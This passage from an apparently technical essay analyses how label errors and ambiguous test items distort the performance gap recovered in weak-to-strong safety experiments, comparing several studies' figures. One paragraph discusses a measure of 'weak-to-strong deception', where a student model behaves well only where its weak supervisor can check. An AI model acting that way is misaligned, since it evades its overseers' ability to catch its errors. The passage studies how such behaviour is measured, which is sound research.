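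Ambiguous items need separate reporting. The FDA warns that discarding a diagnostic test's unclear results is likely to bias its scores, and suggests calculating the scores twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. A researcher could similarly report the PGR without the ambiguous items, with all of them settled in the student's favour, and with all of them settled against it. If the three figures are far apart, the PGR depends mainly on how disputes with no right answer are settled.

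### How many items to adjudicate

The number of agreed items to recheck depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. For the student's accuracy in the example, rechecking 200 of the 740 agreed items estimates the number of shared errors to within about 14, or 1.4 points of accuracy. Halving that margin requires rechecking about 430 items. Very small samples can mislead because they often contain no errors. If a recheck of 50 agreed items finds no wrong labels, the error rate among agreed items could still be nearly 6%, or more than 40 shared errors.

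For the PGR, the simplest plan is to adjudicate 50 items from each of the eight groups, or the whole group if it is smaller. In the example, that is 368 items, and leaving the rest unchecked adds an uncertainty of about ±0.04. Checking more items in the larger groups would reduce it. The group where only the student differs from the label deserves particular attention, because each wrong label there changes the student's lead by two points and the PGR by 0.01. Alonzo and Pepe found a similar imbalance in the chlamydia data, where retesting only half of the agreed negatives increased the standard error of the sensitivity by 15% but hardly affected the standard error of the specificity.

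Adjudication cannot remove the uncertainty from having a limited number of test items. Even with perfect labels, a different set of 1,000 items drawn from the same source could easily give a PGR 0.15 higher or lower. Reducing that margin to 0.10 would take about 2,300 items. In a test of that size, adjudicating 50 items from each group, or 400 in all, would give a total margin of about 0.12.

These numbers assume that the models make their mistakes independently. Models that share mistakes disagree on fewer items, so a smaller test is enough for the same gap between supervisor and ceiling. If that gap is 10 points instead of 20, and the models disagree about as often, the test needs roughly four times as many items for the same precision.

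## How much of the safety shortfall label errors can explain

In the pilot study by Ye and colleagues, the student recovered 18% of the gap between its supervisor and the strong ceiling, which leaves a shortfall of 82%. The direct way to measure how much of that shortfall comes from label errors would be to compute the PGR before and after adjudicating the test set. No published experiment appears to have done this for a safety task. Gains after re-annotation on other tasks, such as GPT-4's ten points on factual consistency, can't answer the question because those studies had no weak supervisor and no student. But we can examine how the existing safety experiments graded their models, and calculate how inaccurate the pilot's labels would have to be to account for its result.

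### Weak-to-strong experiments on harmful content

Two other experiments had models choose the less harmful of two replies: *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Three more trained chatbots on a weak model's preferences or answers and had a judge assess their replies: *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024), *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025).

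| Study | Supervisor → student | Recovery | What decided the score | Recheck of the grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (unsafe prompts) | GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | PGR 0.18 | Mostly where each prompt came from | None described |
| Yang and colleagues | Pairs of GPT-2, OPT and Mistral models | No PGR; student usually ahead as a reward model, not consistently after preference training | The dataset's preferences | None described |
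| Yao and colleagues | Pairs of GPT-2 or Pythia models | No PGR | The same dataset's preferences | None described |
| Tao and Li | OPT-125M → models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters | No PGR; weak labels about as good for training as human ones | A reward model and GPT-4 | Models compared the replies where weak and human labels differed |
| Lyu and colleagues | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters → Llama 2 70B | No PGR, because the main results have no ceiling | A reward model, GPT-4 and people | People repeated some of GPT-4's comparisons |
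| Jeon and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B → Qwen2.5 7B | PGR 0.23 | GPT-4o | None described |

Yang et al. and Yao et al. both used the CAI-Harmless dataset, with 4,000 pairs of replies for testing. Both papers describe the preferences as human choices, but they cite a paper on learning harmlessness from AI feedback as the dataset's source, so a model may have made the choices.

Small models can predict these labels accurately. After training on 4,000 labelled pairs, the smallest GPT-2 matched 90.95% of the test labels, and a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters matched 92.45%. Most of the labels must therefore depend on something simple, perhaps the style of the replies. With a supervisor this accurate, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. Suppose the ceiling model scored 96%, the Pythia supervisor scored 92.45%, and a student recovered half of that gap, for a PGR of 0.50.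 If 1% of the labels were wrong, and the ceiling model reproduced all of those errors while the supervisor and student each gave the correct answer on half of them, the true PGR would be 0.70.

Wrong labels could also distort Yang and colleagues' measure of what they call weak-to-strong deception, in which a student behaves well where its supervisor is knowledgeable and badly elsewhere. In one version of the measure, they took the items on which the ceiling matched the dataset's label and the student did not, then counted how many fell where the ceiling was confident of the label and the supervisor was not. If annotators have a habit of mislabeling certain items and only the ceiling has learned it, this produces the same pattern, and a student that correctly rejects the wrong label is counted as deceptive. Yang and colleagues mention a different ambiguity, that the student may have copied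 its supervisor's mistakes, and for that reason they rely mainly on experiments with conflicting training goals.

### When the grader is not the dataset

Jeon and colleagues trained their models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and used GPT-4o to judge the replies on 1,000 test prompts. The win rates were 59.82% for the weak model, 61.49% for the student and 66.98% for the ceiling. The crowd workers' labels affected the training but not the grading, so learning the crowd workers' habits could help the ceiling only if GPT-4o shared them. The PGR was still low. This is some evidence that a student can fall well short of its ceiling even when errors in the evaluation labels don't favor the ceiling.

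The measured PGR is weak evidence because the scores behind it are so close together. Suppose GPT-4o misjudged two in every 100 of the student's comparisons and made no other mistakes. The true PGR would be 0.51 if both errors had wrongly denied the student a win, and −0.05 if both had wrongly awarded it one.

Lyu and colleagues' results suggest how much the choice of judge can matter. In their method, MACPO, the weak teachers and the student learn from each other's answers over several rounds. GPT-4 and human evaluators each compared the resulting chatbot with three alternatives on two safety datasets. Both judges favoured MACPO in all six comparisons, but their win rates for it differed by 6 to 16 points. GPT-4 gave it more wins on Anthropic's data, and people gave it more on SafeRLHF. A difference between judges that affected the supervisor, student and ceiling equally would cancel out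 of a PGR. But the difference spanned that whole range on Anthropic's data alone, while the entire gap between supervisor and ceiling in Jeon and colleagues' experiment is about 7 points.

Tao and Li come closest to arguing that bad labels explain the shortfall. They trained chatbots on the helpful-and-harmless data, using preferences from a model with only 125 million parameters. A separate reward model scored these chatbots as high as chatbots trained on human preferences, or higher. Burns and colleagues had found a large shortfall on preferences, but they measured it by accuracy on a preference test set. Tao and Li argue that this metric is questionable because human preferences are so noisy.

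Tao and Li base this on the 39.4% of pairs where the weak model disagreed with the human label. In 44.3% of those pairs, the reward model scored the weak model's choice higher. They conclude that the weak model's preference was better in nearly half of the disagreements, but choosing at random would have picked the weak model's choice in 50% of them.

They also asked GPT-4 to choose the better reply ten times for each of 100 disputed and 100 undisputed pairs. Its more frequent choice made up an average of 84% of the ten answers on undisputed pairs and 66% on disputed ones. Ten random choices would average 62%, so GPT-4 had hardly any stable preference on most of the disputed pairs. This suggests replies of nearly equal quality more than clear mistakes by the human annotators, though a better judge might have found differences that GPT-4 missed. The disputes are between the supervisor and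 the human labels, so they do not show whether a student is right when it overrides the supervisor.

The reward model's scores may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of bad labels. Training on all the weak labels raised a chatbot's score by 2.61 points. Training only on pairs where the weak model had contradicted the human label still raised it by 1.79, more than two thirds as much. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from something other than correct labels, such as learning what a chatbot's reply normally looks like.

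### What better training can recover

Changing the training method can greatly increase recovery even when the judge stays the same. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, trains the student on several weak models at once and learns how much weight to give each. With three weak models, it raised the PGR on harmlessness from 0.23 to 0.53, removing about two fifths of the original shortfall. Giving the three models equal weight did not help (PGR 0.22).

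Training can also make recovery worse. When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL for longer than usual on labels from the smallest GPT-2, it became less accurate than its supervisor. By contrast, the AI agents that Wen and colleagues ran closed nearly the whole gap on general chat preferences, although earlier methods had recovered little on the same test labels. That was not a safety task, and the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, but the result shows that a low PGR need not mean the labels are bad.

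EleutherAI, a research group, had less success changing the training. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 21 ordinary language datasets. It tried new loss functions, repeated training on the student's own labels, and removing the most doubtful-looking 10% of the weak labels, but none of these helped consistently. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, much of the ceiling's remaining lead would have to come from what it learned from the dataset's labels, which could include the annotators' habits. The improvements from RAVEN and from Wen and colleagues' agents count against this explanation, at least for preference tasks. Nobody seems to have tried comparable methods on the pilot's unsafe prompts.

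### What the pilot's scores allow

The correction formula given earlier, *a* = *m* + *e*(2*r* − 1), shows what label errors could do to the pilot's result. Here *e* is the share of evaluation labels that are wrong, and *r* is the share of the mislabelled items that a model gets right. With the pilot's scores of 0.725, 0.750 and 0.863, the corrected PGR is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.025 + 2e\,(r_{\text{student}} - r_{\text{weak}})}{0.138 + 2e\,(r_{\text{ceiling}} - r_{\text{weak}})}$$

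Suppose the true PGR is 0.50 and the supervisor's score of 0.725 is correct. This could happen if correcting the labels raised the student's score by about 2.9 points and lowered the ceiling's by the same amount. If 6% of the labels are wrong, the student would then have to be right on about 74% of the mislabelled prompts, the ceiling on about 26%, and the supervisor on half.

Other combinations give the same PGR. The general condition is

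$$e\,(2r_{\text{student}} - r_{\text{ceiling}} - r_{\text{weak}}) = 0.044$$

At least 2.2% of the labels must therefore be wrong, and 2.2% is enough only if the student is right on every mislabelled prompt while the supervisor and the ceiling are wrong on all of them. The student needs a much smaller advantage when errors are common. If 20% of the labels are wrong, and the supervisor and the ceiling are right on half of the mislabelled prompts, the student needs to be right on only 61% of them.

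The corrected PGR depends on both the error rate and the pattern of errors:

| Right on mislabelled prompts: supervisor, student, ceiling | 3% of labels wrong | 6% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on other prompts (random errors) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50%, 50%, 30% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 50%, 60%, 30% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 50%, 74%, 26% | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 50%, 40%, 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
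| 60%, 45%, 45% | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

In the last two rows, the student reproduces more of the label errors than its supervisor does, so part of its apparent improvement comes from matching wrong labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, the student's small lead becomes a small deficit in the last row.

Nobody knows this dataset's true error rate, so the percentages in the table are assumptions. Correction rates in other safety datasets range from 0.5% to about 20%, which is too wide to give a useful estimate. Most of the pilot's prompts labelled safe are probably harmless, so the errors are more likely to be among the 6,421 labelled unsafe, which make up 56% of the data. If the test set has the same mix and all the errors are among its "unsafe" prompts, an overall error rate of 6% means that more than one in ten of those prompts is really safe.

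A PGR of 0.50 at that error rate is also hard to reach, because the student and the ceiling would have to differ by about 48 percentage points on the mislabelled prompts. In the factual consistency test, GPT-4 and the weaker fine-tuned model differed by about that much, but GPT-4 had never trained on the faulty labels. The pilot's student learned from a supervisor that had trained on the dataset's labels, so it would be surprising if the student had avoided so many of the errors that the ceiling learned.

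The way Ye and colleagues built the dataset is another reason for doubt. A wrong label will often belong to a harmless prompt from a collection of harmful ones. A model can match that label by recognising the collection's style, and the supervisor had as much opportunity to learn this as the ceiling model did. If the supervisor, student and ceiling models all learned it equally well, correcting the labels would leave the PGR at 0.18.

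The third row of the table is a milder possibility, in which the student avoids somewhat more of the errors than its supervisor and the ceiling has learned many of them. Label errors would then explain about a sixth of the shortfall at an error rate of 6%, and about a third at 10%. To explain all of it, the corrected scores of the student and the ceiling would have to be equal, which requires

$$e\,(r_{\text{student}} - r_{\text{ceiling}}) = 0.0565$$

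At an error rate of 6%, label errors could explain the shortfall only if the student were right on nearly every mislabelled prompt and the ceiling model on almost none. At 20%, the student's accuracy on those prompts would only have to be 28 percentage points higher than the ceiling model's.

If the test had 1,000 prompts and 150 overrides, sampling error alone could easily have moved the pilot's PGR by 0.15 in either direction, which is more than many of the differences in the table.

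### Three ways to score ambiguous items

These calculations assume that every prompt has a right label. If some prompts are ambiguous, the PGR also depends on how the researcher scores them. The researcher could drop the ambiguous items, count every model's answer to them as correct, or score each answer by the share of annotators who chose it.

Suppose that the pilot's test had 1,000 prompts, that 100 of them are ambiguous, and that the other 900 labels are right. For simplicity, annotators split 60–40 on each ambiguous prompt, and the evaluation label is always the majority's choice. Two invented cases produce the pilot's published scores:

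| Matches with the label on the 100 ambiguous prompts: supervisor, student, ceiling | PGR as published | Ambiguous prompts dropped | Counted as correct for everyone | Graded by annotators' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 50, 80 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 50, 70, 80 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

In the first case, the ceiling model has learned which way the annotators lean on ambiguous prompts, which accounts for 25 points of its lead over the supervisor. The student's answers don't follow that pattern. Without the ambiguous prompts, the student leads the supervisor by 30 points and the ceiling model leads it by 113, so the PGR rises to 0.27. In the second case, 20 points of the student's 25-point lead came from ambiguous prompts. The student has corrected very little of the supervisor's error, and without those prompts the PGR falls to 0.05.

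Dropping the ambiguous prompts always gives the same PGR as counting them as correct for every model, because either way they don't contribute to the differences between models. But accuracy differs: in the first case, the student scores 77.8% if the ambiguous prompts are dropped and 80.0% if they are counted as correct. Researchers who report accuracy as well as the PGR should therefore say which method they used.

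Grading by annotators' shares keeps a little of the original difference because it weights each prompt by the majority's lead. A prompt with a 60–40 split counts for a fifth as much as a clear one. With a 90–10 split, it would count for four fifths as much, and the PGR in the first case would be 0.20, close to the published figure. Grading by shares therefore gives a different result from dropping the prompts mainly when the votes are lopsided, which is also when the minority is most likely to be mistaken.

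Dropping the ambiguous items is the most direct way to count how many errors the student corrected. The share of annotators who chose each label is more useful for measuring how well a model reflects the range of opinion, but that requires several careful annotators per item, and the pilot has only one label per prompt.

### Recovery and the share of correct overrides

Adjudicating a test set gives a new PGR and shows what share of the student's overrides are real corrections. That share indicates how far to trust the student when it contradicts its supervisor.

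On items with one right answer out of two, the two figures are linked. Let *D* be the share of items on which the student overrides its supervisor, *G* the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, and *p* the share of overrides that are corrections. The student's lead is the corrections minus the new mistakes, or *D*(2*p* − 1), and it also equals PGR × *G*. Therefore

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{PGR}\times G}{D}\right)$$

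For the pilot, PGR × *G* is 0.025. If all the labels are correct, *D* can range from 0.025, where every override is correct, to 0.525, where the two models never make the same mistake. The same PGR of 0.18 is therefore compatible with any share of correct overrides from 100% down to 52%.

Either figure can be high while the other is much lower. Suppose a test has 1,000 items with a right answer, of which the supervisor gets 700 right and the ceiling 900, and another 300 items that are ambiguous. If the researcher leaves the ambiguous items out of the PGR but counts all the overrides, two students might compare like this:

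| | Corrections | New mistakes | Overrides on ambiguous items | PGR | Share of overrides that are corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student that rarely overrides | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 95% |
| Student that often overrides | 240 | 90 | 150 | 0.75 | 50% |

The student that rarely overrides its supervisor has barely improved on it, but its overrides are usually right. The other student is a much better classifier overall, yet only half of its overrides correct a mistake. The PGR is more informative for choosing which model to use. The share of correct overrides matters more for using the student's disagreements to find mistakes in the supervisor's labels.

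Cleaning the labels can also change one figure much more than the other. Suppose again that the pilot's student overrode its supervisor on 150 of 1,000 prompts, and that 6% of the labels are wrong:

| Right on mislabelled prompts: supervisor, student, ceiling | Corrected PGR | Corrected share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.18 | 58% |
| 50%, 50%, 30% | 0.22 | 58% |
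| 50%, 74%, 26% | 0.49 | 68% |
| 60%, 45%, 45% | 0.06 | 52% |

In the second row, the PGR rises only because the ceiling's score falls, and the student's overrides are no better than they looked before. In the third row, the PGR almost triples, but the share of correct overrides rises by only ten percentage points, and about a third of the overrides are still mistakes.

Even when both figures stay the same, adjudication may change which overrides count as corrections. If 20 of the 150 overrides are on mislabelled prompts, adjudication reverses the verdict on all 20. Ten apparent mistakes might become corrections and ten apparent corrections might become mistakes, which would leave both totals unchanged. Without adjudication, a researcher studying what kinds of error the student corrects would have misclassified all 20.
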